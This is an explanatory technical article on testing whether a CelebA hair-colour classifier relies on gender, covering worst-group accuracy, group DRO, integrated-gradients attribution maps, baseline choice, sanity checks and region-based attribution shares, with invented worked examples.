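# Testing whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature with attribution maps and the insertion game

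## The hair-colour classifier that may be using gender

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels on a large set of pictures. The classifier can learn to use anything in those pictures that helps predict the label. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that picked up markers specific to each hospital instead of disease in the lung.

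Ordinary testing rarely reveals that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. The feature predicts the label there too, so accuracy stays high. Researchers therefore try to find out which parts of a picture a model's answer depends on. A commonly studied case is a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour and may be using their gender to do it.

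### The photographs and the four groups

The photographs come from CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues built to train networks to recognise facial attributes in uncontrolled pictures (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as Smiling, Eyeglasses, Blond Hair and Male. The official split has 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings) and 19,962 for testing (*SEMASIA*, 2026).

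*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned CelebA into a test of whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature. The classifier must predict the Blond Hair label, and the Male label is the spurious feature. The paper calls every image without the blond label "dark", which includes most grey-haired and bald people. Two hair colours and two genders make four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the size of each group, and *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) reports how well a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, did on three of them.

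| Group | Training images | Share of training set | ResNet-34 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 44.0% | not reported |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.7% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 92.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.85% | 23.6% |

About 24% of the women are blond, but only 2% of the men. A rule that labelled every woman blond and every man dark would be right on just 55% of the training images, while labelling everyone dark would be right on 85%. This model scores too well to be using gender instead of hair colour, but it could be using gender as well. Since "dark" is the correct answer for 98% of men, a model would lose little accuracy by requiring much stronger evidence of blond hair for a man than for a woman.

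The 23.6% figure should be treated with some caution. *HSFM* (2026), which uses the same task, reports 180 blond men in the test set and 182 in the validation set. With so few images, chance alone could shift the result by about six percentage points either way. The figure may also describe the validation images, or an average over several models, because 43 correct answers out of 182 gives 23.6% but no whole number out of 180 does. In a separate table, Yang and colleagues report that their standard ResNet-34 has an accuracy of 49.90%, plus or minus 8.69, on its worst group. By either figure, the model does far worse on blond men than on the other two groups in the first table, but how much worse depends on the training run.

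### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because blond men make up 0.9% of the test images. A model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of label and spurious feature. Their 50-layer ResNet reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

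The same network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including blond men, but did not generalize well to new images of blond men. Changing the training settings moved accuracy on blond men, the worst group, between 25.0% and 47.8%, while average accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.8%.

Sagawa and colleagues also proposed a remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training makes the average error over all images small. Group DRO instead looks for the model parameters θ that solve

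$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \text{(average loss on group } g\text{)},$$

where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse, so that training concentrates on whichever group is doing badly. On its own this changed nothing: worst-group accuracy remained at 41.1%, because the network could already fit every training image. When the researchers combined it with a strong penalty on large parameters, the figure rose to 86.7%, and with a single pass through the training data it rose to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by two or three points in exchange.

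With group DRO, 1,387 photographs of blond men are evidently enough for a network to learn to recognise most blond men it wasn't trained on, so their hair is not intrinsically too hard to classify. But the ordinary network was trained differently, so this result doesn't show what it was computing when it failed.

### What low accuracy on blond men leaves open

Reliance on gender would produce low accuracy on blond men, but so would several other things. The simplest is that the training set has only 1,387 blond men, compared with 22,880 blond women. The network may memorize details of the men's individual photographs without learning anything that generalizes to new faces.

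Blond men may also look different in ways that matter to the task. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. If it fails on landbirds pictured over water, it may be using the whole background, or one object that tends to appear there, such as a boat. Or it may be using the bird itself, but failing because birds over water are more often in flight and so appear smaller. Accuracy on this group is low in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Similarly, a hair-colour classifier could use the whole face to judge gender, use a single cue such as lipstick, or look only at hair but need a lot of it. The paper cites earlier work that found hidden biases in CelebA involving hair length and the visible area of hair.

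A small calculation with invented numbers shows how completely these explanations can coincide. A classifier ends by computing a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. With two classes only the difference *z* between the blond logit and the dark logit matters: the model answers "blond" when *z* is above zero, and converts it to a probability of blond by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let *h* be 1 for blond hair and 0 for dark, and *m* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and suppose one classifier computes

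$$z = 4h - 5m - 1.$$

A blond woman gets 3 (a probability of 95%), a dark-haired woman −1, a dark-haired man −6, and a blond man −2 (12%). The classifier is right on three groups and wrong on blond men. Now take another, which has no term for gender and measures only the fraction *a* of the picture that blond hair covers:

$$z = 20a - 4.$$

The second classifier gives a score of 3 to a woman whose long blond hair covers 35% of the picture, −2 to a man whose short blond hair covers 10%, and −4 to anyone with dark hair. Its answers match those of the first classifier in all four groups, so comparing group accuracies cannot distinguish the two.

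Faulty labels also complicate matters. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) note in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that a professional labelling company produced the labels and that the dataset's creators never described the criteria. When two people independently relabelled 1,000 of the images, they disagreed about blond hair on 101 and about Male on 23. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same face twice, of which 112 have contradictory blond labels and 12 have contradictory Male labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports that the labels agree with human evaluators about 85% of the time across all 40 attributes. The Male label records how a person looked to an annotator. Serianni and colleagues point out that it forces everyone's appearance into one of two categories and assumes that appearance reveals gender identity.

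Label errors that hardly matter in a large group can matter a good deal in a small one. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, 4.2% of 500 images with the Male label were mislabelled. At that rate, roughly 2,900 of the 68,261 images of men in the training set would be mislabelled. If blond hair were as common among them as among women in general, they would account for about 690 of the 1,387 "blond men". This estimate may well be wrong, since the 4.2% is based on only 21 images and the audit did not examine blond people separately, but it illustrates how large the problem could be. Women wrongly labelled as men would inflate the measured accuracy of a model that relies on gender, because it would classify them as blond and be marked correct. Brown-haired men wrongly labelled blond would lower it, because the model would correctly classify them as dark-haired and be marked wrong.

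The hair labels may themselves depend on gender. The 50-layer network matched the blond labels on 94.8% of test images, whereas the two people in the relabelling exercise matched each other on 89.9%, so the network has presumably learned some of the original annotators' habits. If those annotators were more likely to call light brown hair blond on a woman than on a man, a model that copies them will also depend on gender.

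### Reliance, and why it is a separate claim

Discussions of such classifiers often conflate three claims: that gender and hair colour are correlated in the photographs, that a model could exploit this correlation, and that a given model does. The counts establish the first claim, with a correlation coefficient between the blond and Male labels of about −0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. They describe only the dataset, so they can't show whether a model trained on it uses gender.

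A model can exploit the correlation only if it can infer gender from the pixels, and it very probably can. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained only to tell people apart developed internal units that responded to gender, race and age, without being given labels for them. But a network can contain information that has no effect on a particular output. For example, a hair-colour classifier may have a unit that separates men from women but give that unit a weight of zero in the blond logit.

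A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, changes its output. In the first invented classifier, changing *m* from 1 to 0 for a blond man moves *z* from −2 to 3, which flips the answer. In the second, the same change with the hair held fixed leaves *z* unchanged. Reliance is not defined by accuracy, so a model can rely on gender and still classify most blond women correctly, or misclassify most blond men without relying on gender. Reliance is also a matter of degree, since the output may change a little or a lot.

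Applying the definition requires deciding what counts as the feature. A photograph has no single variable for gender. Jaw, brows, make-up, facial hair and hair length all carry information about it, but hair length is equally a property of hair. Whether the second classifier relies on a component of gender therefore depends on whether the investigator treats length as part of gender or part of hair. The investigator has to decide this before testing, or the same result will support either conclusion.

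### The check in two steps

The check tries to detect reliance from a single photograph, without altering anybody's gender. A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The gradient of a logit gives the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if each of these numbers increased slightly. The first invented classifier has only two inputs, and the gradient of *z* is 4 for hair and −5 for gender. In a real network the gradient changes from one picture to the next, and can change as a single picture brightens or fades. An attribution map uses such information to give every pixel a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output, and people usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the photograph. Yang and colleagues explain the underlying idea as subtraction, where a feature's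 attribution is the output for the whole picture minus the output with that feature set to zero.

The investigator first computes an attribution map for a prediction, usually with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one. The investigator then plays the insertion game of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko. Starting from an empty or blurred picture, a program restores the photograph's pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's output along the way. The insertion score is the area under the resulting curve, so it is high when the output rises early. Yang and colleagues used these methods on CelebA to compare differently trained models. They work on pixels, but a person has to recognise hair colour and gender in those pixels, and a strand of long blond hair can indicate both.

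## Computing an integrated-gradients map

The gradient at the photograph itself can miss the very inputs that produced the answer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU(*u*) equals *u* when *u* is positive and 0 otherwise. As *x* grows from 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaches 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give no credit to the only input the function has. Image networks flatten out in the same way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, faded photographs in from a baseline picture and plotted the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. The output for the correct class rose early in the fade and then barely changed.

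Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this problem by collecting gradients along the whole fade. Write *x* for the photograph, *x′* for the baseline and *F* for the output under study. The attribution of the *i*-th number in the photograph is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, at α = 1 the photograph, and at α = 0.3 a blend in which every value is 30% of the way from the baseline to the photograph. The integral is the average gradient over all these blends, and the factor in front is the photograph's value minus the baseline's. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the difference is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full rise in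 the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the formula by axioms, properties that any attribution method should have. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the output at the image minus the output at the baseline. Sensitivity requires an input to get a non-zero attribution if the image and the baseline differ only in that input and give different outputs, and a zero attribution if the function ignores it. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same map, even if they are built differently. Linearity requires the map for a weighted sum of two networks to be the weighted sum of their maps. The mathematics comes from work in economics on splitting a project's cost among its participants. Any smooth path from baseline to image yields a method with these properties, but the straight line is the only single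 path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

### How the method divides credit

Suppose a classifier's output depends on just two quantities: a hair cue *h*, which measures how strongly the picture shows blond hair, and a gender cue *g*, which measures how strongly it shows make-up or some other feature more common among the women in the photographs. Both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. Let the output be

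$$f = 2h + 3g + 4hg .$$

Along the straight path, both cues equal α. The gradient for *h* is 2 + 4α, which averages 4, and the gradient for *g* is 3 + 4α, which averages 5. These averages add up to 9, which equals *f*(1,1) − *f*(0,0). Removing the blond hair from the photograph lowers the output by 6, from 9 to 3, while removing the gender cue lowers it by 7, from 9 to 2. The two drops add up to 13 because each includes the whole joint term of 4, whereas IG splits that term equally between the cues.

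In a second classifier, either cue is enough on its own:

$$f = \min(1,\ h + g).$$

Here *h* + *g* reaches 1 halfway along the path. Both gradients are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each cue gets an attribution of 0.5. Removing only the gender cue changes nothing, because the hair cue alone keeps the output at 1. For someone with dark hair, the output would depend only on *g*, so the model does rely on gender, though not in this photograph.

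Integrated gradients can also miss a feature that affects the output. With *f* = 2*h* − 3*g* + 6*hg*, the gender cue lowers the output early in the path, when there is little hair, and raises it later. The two effects cancel, so gender gets an attribution of zero, although removing it would cut the output from 5 to 2.

| Output | IG, hair | IG, gender | Drop without hair | Drop without gender cue |
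|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*h* + 3*g* + 4*hg* | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| min(1, *h* + *g*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2*h* − 3*g* + 6*hg* | 5 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

An IG map therefore divides credit for the difference between two outputs, whereas reliance is defined by the effect of an edit. The credit matches the size of that effect when the cues have separate, constant effects, as in the earlier invented classifier *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, where *m* is 1 for a man. Relative to a baseline with *h* = *m* = 0, a blond man gets 4 for hair and −5 for gender, and editing either cue would change *z* by the size of its credit.

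Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that models can share an attribution for a feature and still respond in arbitrarily different ways when that feature changes near the photograph. The result holds for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG, and for every class of models rich enough to include ordinary neural networks. IG integrates over the model's behaviour from the baseline to the photograph, so a strong response close to the photograph can cancel against an opposite response far from it. Someone who sees only the map therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing about how the model responds near the photograph.

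The main theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and integrated gradients may be much more reliable for a classifier trained on photographs of faces. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend instead running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, such as edited photographs for a hair-colour classifier.

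### The baseline and dark hair

Because the formula multiplies by *x_i* − *x′_i*, a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero attribution however the network uses it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and usually scores near zero. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with this baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the whale's black parts. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the same failure for dark objects in general. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin cancer because melanomas are dark and would get almost no attribution.

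Dark hair raises the same difficulty. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a pixel of black hair has a value of 0.05, a pixel of skin 0.60 and a pixel of blond hair 0.80. If the average gradient is 0.01 for all three, their attributions are 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.008. The skin gets twelve times as much attribution as the black hair, although the network is equally sensitive to both. A map for a dark-haired man could then highlight mostly his face and look like evidence that the model uses gender, even if the model had used his hair. Blond hair is bright enough to avoid this problem, so maps for blond and dark-haired people would differ even if the classifier treated them identically.

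With a white baseline, the problem affects pale blond hair instead. With a uniform baseline in the dataset's average colour, it affects whatever matches that colour, which for portraits might be skin or light brown hair. Investigators can use an average-colour baseline by accident, because many programs subtract the average colour before passing a picture to the network, and an array of zeros then represents that colour instead of black.

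A blurred copy of the photograph is another common baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours, since smooth areas change little when blurred. It has a further drawback for hair colour, because moderate blurring removes the strands but leaves a blond patch on top of the head. If the blond-minus-dark score *z* is 3 for the photograph and 2.5 for the blurred copy, the attributions add up to only 0.5, so the map explains little of why the model answered "blond".

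Sampled baselines avoid committing to one picture. Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from a set *D*, usually the training images:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

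No single colour gets zero attribution by construction, but the average needs more samples to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

The person shown in the baseline also matters when testing for reliance on gender. Suppose a classifier computes *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, where *h* is 1 for blond hair, *m* is 1 for men, and both are otherwise 0. A blond woman scores 3, but would score −2 if she were a man. A baseline of *h* = *m* = 0 still gives gender an attribution of 0, because *m* = 0 represents a woman rather than the absence of gender. Averaging the attributions over baselines from the CelebA training images gives 3.4 for hair and 2.1 for gender, since 15% of the images show blond people and 42% show men.

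*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a method for microscope slides, draws its baselines from the opposite class, so it compares a slide containing a tumour with tumour-free slides. For a photograph of a blond man, the equivalent baselines would be photographs of dark-haired people. In the invented classifier, gender would get an attribution of 0 if those people were all men and −5 if they were all women. An investigator looking for gender therefore needs baselines that differ from the photograph in gender. Real faces do not line up pixel for pixel, so the contrast would be less clean than with the invented classifier's two numbers.

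Comparisons have not found a baseline that works best everywhere. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and recorded how far the logit fell. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them. This result may partly reflect the scoring, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the filler image in insertion and deletion tests can favour particular attribution methods.

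*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines, apparently with its own variant of IG. On a measure it labels ISC, where higher is better, uniform random noise scored higher than zeros on the network EVA-02 (0.618 against 0.591) but lower on ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489). Rankings also changed with the measure. On EVA-02, the baseline it calls window permutation came first of the twelve by one measure and last by the other two.

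### Other paths

The path between the two pictures also affects how the attribution is split. For *f* = 2*h* + 3*g* + 4*hg*, a path that introduces all the hair before any of the gender cue gives 2 to hair and 7 to the gender cue. The reverse order gives 6 to hair and 3 to the gender cue. Both splits satisfy completeness because they add up to 9.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step the method changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. In the two-cue example it would introduce the hair first, because the hair's gradient is 2 and the other cue's is 3. It would then attribute 2 to the hair and 7 to the other cue, where IG attributes 4 and 5. Kapishnikov and colleagues show that the maps have less noise outside the object. For *N* input numbers,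 the path can be up to √*N* times as long as the straight line, and the program must compute its steps one after another.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead add the picture's broad structure first and its fine detail last. They break the difference between the photograph and the baseline into components using singular value decomposition, a standard way to separate a table of numbers into patterns ranked by size, and add the largest components early. They state that this order is optimal only for approximating the picture and does not guarantee a faithful map.

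Such an ordering could bias a test of whether the classifier relies on hair or gender. A large area of blond hair would tend to appear before the details of the eyes and mouth, and under *f* = min(1, *h* + *g*) the cue that appears first receives all the attribution. A cleaner-looking map could therefore give gender less weight only because of the order in which the method introduces features.

### Which output to attribute

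Most programs that compute IG ask the user to pick a class and then use its logit. But raising both logits by the same amount leaves the probability of "blond" unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything. Let *s*(*x*) be any function of the image and add it to every logit. In the formula for the probability, it multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor:

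$$\frac{e^{b + s}}{e^{b + s} + e^{d + s}} = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + e^{d}},$$

where *b* and *d* are the blond and dark logits. Every probability stays the same, on every image. But the gradient of the blond logit has gained the gradient of *s*, and by linearity its IG map has gained the IG map of *s*.

Mapping only one logit could hide reliance on gender completely. Suppose the blond logit is *b* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1 and the dark logit is *d* = 0. For a blond man and a baseline of *h* = *m* = 0, the map of *b* gives gender an attribution of −5. Adding 5*m* to both logits changes the blond logit to 4*h* − 1 and the dark logit to 5*m*. The model's probabilities stay the same, but the map of its blond logit now gives gender an attribution of 0.

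Attributing the difference between the two logits solves the problem, because

$$(b + s) - (d + s) = b - d .$$

The added function cancels in the difference before any gradient is computed. In the example, the difference is 4*h* − 5*m* − 1 for both models, so gender's attribution is −5 in each. Some two-class networks have only one output, which already serves as this difference.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against interpreting models through the gradients of individual logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the risk with an altered VGG19 network, whose logit heatmaps kept highlighting the upper left corner while its probability heatmaps stayed the same as before the alteration. Such examples are constructed deliberately, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look as sensible as they do, so the distortion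 in a given hair-colour classifier may be small. Taking the difference between the logits takes almost no extra computation, though, and avoids the need to check how large the distortion is.

Attributing the probability would also remove the shift, but a probability flattens out near 0 and 1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods like IG performed better on logits than on probabilities. The logit difference removes the shift and stays on the logit scale.

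The chosen output's value at the baseline is worth checking. A black picture may be neutral for a network that recognises objects, but a hair-colour classifier could well label it "dark". If *z* is −6 for both the black picture and a dark-haired man, the attributions in his map must add up to zero, the difference between the two outputs.

### Steps, signs and colour channels

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over *m* evenly spaced blends:

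$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} .$$

With *f* = 2*h* + 3*g* + 4*hg*, ten steps give attributions of 4.2 for *h* and 5.2 for *g*, which add up to 9.4 instead of the exact total of 9. A hundred steps give 4.02 and 5.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 steps.

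The investigator can use completeness to check whether the number of steps, *m*, is large enough. This means summing the attributions, comparing the total with *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), and increasing *m* if the gap is large. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest judging the gap relative to the size of the output itself, which avoids trouble when the two outputs are nearly equal. Because the check tests only the total, it can miss errors in different pixels that cancel. Completeness also holds for every baseline, so a map that misses dark hair can still pass.

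The map then holds three attributions per pixel, one for each colour channel. These can be combined by adding either their signed values or their absolute values, but only the signed sum preserves completeness. If a pixel gets +0.03 for red, +0.02 for green and −0.05 for blue, the signed sum is 0 and the absolute sum is 0.10. Mixed signs like these are plausible in blond hair, because a yellowish colour has high red and green values and a low blue one.

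The sign of each pixel's total matters even more. In the example of the blond man, hair contributes +4 and gender −5. The insertion game would restore the hair pixels first and the gender pixels last under a signed ranking, but the gender pixels first under a ranking by absolute value. Sturmfels and colleagues display the absolute value of the signed channel total and cap it at the 99th percentile, which suits a heatmap but discards the sign. The cap also creates a tie among the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224-by-224 image. For a diabetic eye-disease network, Sundararajan and colleagues instead drew positive attributions in green and negative ones in red.

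### The randomisation test

A heatmap can look convincing even if it reflects the input image more than the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down through 17 blocks, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the model learned should change as the learned weights are replaced.

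The result for IG depended on how they compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable by eye after they had randomised several blocks. They also calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when they used absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for IG on an Inception network.

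In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. IG maps of handwritten digits still showed the digit, even though the labels were now unrelated to it.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had replied to an earlier version of this work, using the same kind of digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in such an image are black, so with a black baseline they get zero attribution from any network, trained or random. These shared zeros raise the correlation between absolute values. When they left those pixels out, the correlation after randomising the output layer dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, so the factor *x_i* − *x′_i* accounts for the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.0. They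 claimed only that the original comparison had not shown IG to be insensitive to the weights, not that IG was trustworthy.

The factor (*x* − *x′*) also explains why an outline is visible in the map. For a linear model with weights *w*, the IG map is (*x* − *x′*) multiplied by *w*, pixel by pixel, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the photograph. Because CelebA pictures are portraits, we can expect a map from an untrained network to show a face.

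An investigator can repeat the test on a hair-colour classifier by randomising its last layer and comparing signed maps before and after. The result needs careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it depends on the images. Maps from trained and random networks differed more clearly when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Sturmfels and colleagues built a set of digit images in which noise scattered over the whole image encoded the label. An accurate network and a random one produced similar maps for these images, and the accurate network's map correctly covered the whole image.

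## Measuring how much of the map falls on hair, face and background

Judging by eye whether a map lies on the hair is unreliable, as Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) show in *FaceX*. They trained a classifier to tell men from women on photographs in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick. In maps for six randomly chosen photographs, the mouth stood out in some and hardly at all in others. Averaged over the whole test set, however, the lips ranked first of all the regions of the face.

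A handful of maps can mislead by chance. Suppose a hair-colour classifier's map highlights the face in 30% of photographs. Someone who looks at six maps chosen at random has a 12% chance of seeing no highlighted face and a 26% chance of seeing three or more. Sarridis and colleagues argue that a visual impression is also neither objective nor repeatable, since two people can disagree about the same maps. A measurement therefore needs many photographs to reduce the effect of chance and a fixed rule to make the result repeatable.

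### Region masks and shares

The rule starts from region masks, which mark the pixels in each part of the picture. CelebAMask-HQ provides masks for 30,000 of the CelebA photographs and divides each one into up to 19 regions, including hair, skin, nose, lips, eyes, eyebrows, clothing and background. Sarridis and colleagues used a separate network to predict masks for photographs that lacked them. They also removed the 30,000 photographs from their training data, so that they measured the maps only on pictures the classifier had not seen.

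Let *A_i* be the attribution of pixel *i*, with the three colour channels already added together. The share of a region *R* is

$$\text{share}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |A_i|}{\sum_{i} |A_i|} .$$

Large regions collect more attribution simply because they have more pixels, so it helps to divide the share by the fraction of the picture that the region covers. A map that spread its attribution evenly would give every region a ratio of 1. Here is an invented example for one photograph:

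| Region | Share of pixels | Share of absolute attribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Face | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Everything else | 55% | 25% | 0.45 |

Per pixel, hair gets four times as much attribution as the background and clothing, and the face gets more than three times as much. The ratio of a region's share of the attribution to its share of the picture matters most when comparing people. If a woman's hair covers 35% of her picture and a man's covers 10% of his, a completely even map puts 35% of the attribution on her hair and 10% on his, but the ratio is 1 for both.

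Sarridis and colleagues use a measure similar to the ratio. They add up the attribution inside a region, divide by the number of pixels in the region, and average over all photographs that contain it. Ranking regions this way favours small ones. Lips that cover 1% of the picture and have a ratio of 4 would rank above the hair in the table, yet they would hold only 4% of the attribution. The share is therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

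The formula uses absolute values because signed shares can be meaningless. With the invented classifier *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, a blond man gets +4 for hair and −5 for gender. These add up to −1, so hair's signed share would be −400%. The absolute shares are 44% for hair and 56% for gender. But absolute values mix evidence for "blond" with evidence against it. Computing separate shares for the positive and negative attributions avoids this.

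The shares also depend on the baseline. In the earlier example, the baseline is black and the network is equally sensitive to every pixel. If hair covers 25% of the picture and the face 20%, black hair gets 9% of the attribution that falls on the two regions, and blond hair gets 63%. It is safer to compare different models on the same photographs with the same baseline, for instance an ordinary classifier and one trained on equal numbers of blond men and blond women.

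### Gender has no region of its own

If 45% of the attribution falls on hair and 30% on the face, that doesn't mean the classifier relies 45% on hair and 30% on gender. CelebAMask-HQ has a mask for hair but none for gender, because signs of gender appear all over the picture. *CAT* (2022), which proposes a way to train fairer classifiers of facial attributes, lists the CelebA labels it treats as masculine or feminine. These include bushy or arched eyebrows, moustaches, rosy cheeks, lipstick, earrings and neckties, which belong to at least five masks. The list also includes baldness, sideburns and a receding hairline, which alter the hair region itself.

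Hair length is the most awkward cue. Two classifiers could both use only hair pixels, with one computing *z* = 4*h* − 1 and the other computing *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1, where *m* is 1 if the hair is short and 0 otherwise. Both would have a hair share of 100%, because all their attribution would fall on hair. But the second would give a short-haired blond man a score of −2, and a score of 3 if his hair were long. If the investigator has decided to count length as part of gender, the second classifier relies on gender despite its hair share of 100%.

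Attribution on the face is just as ambiguous, because it can reflect a legitimate cue. Eyebrows are often roughly the same colour as the hair, so a classifier could use them to judge hair colour. Attribution on lipstick or a beard would be harder to explain this way, so separate masks for lips, brows and skin are more useful than a single face mask. They narrow down the possible cues, but a person still has to guess what the classifier is using within each mask.

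### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

It makes sense to test these shares on pictures where part of the image cannot help predict the label before trusting them on photographs. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, from the handwritten digits in MNIST. Each picture has two squares of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One square holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, holds the same pattern of lines in every picture, so it carries no information about the label. The digit is on top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

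The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on these pictures classified 99.99% of new ones correctly. Blacking out the whole null block almost never changed their answers. But gradient maps for ordinarily trained networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They hypothesize that the network has to respond to digits in both positions, so its gradient for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. To test this, they made a version in which the digit was always on top, and the null block disappeared from the maps. They also analyzed a simplified setting in which the signal sits in one of several blocks, chosen at random, and further blocks contain only noise. They proved that for a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large in every block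 where the signal could have been and zero in the noise blocks. With five possible positions, a fifth of this classifier's gradient falls on the block that holds the signal.

Integrated gradients (IG) also leaks. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with IG and several other attribution methods, and all of them highlighted the null block in ordinarily trained networks. None of them did when the digit was always on top, or when the networks were trained adversarially, on pictures deliberately altered to fool them.

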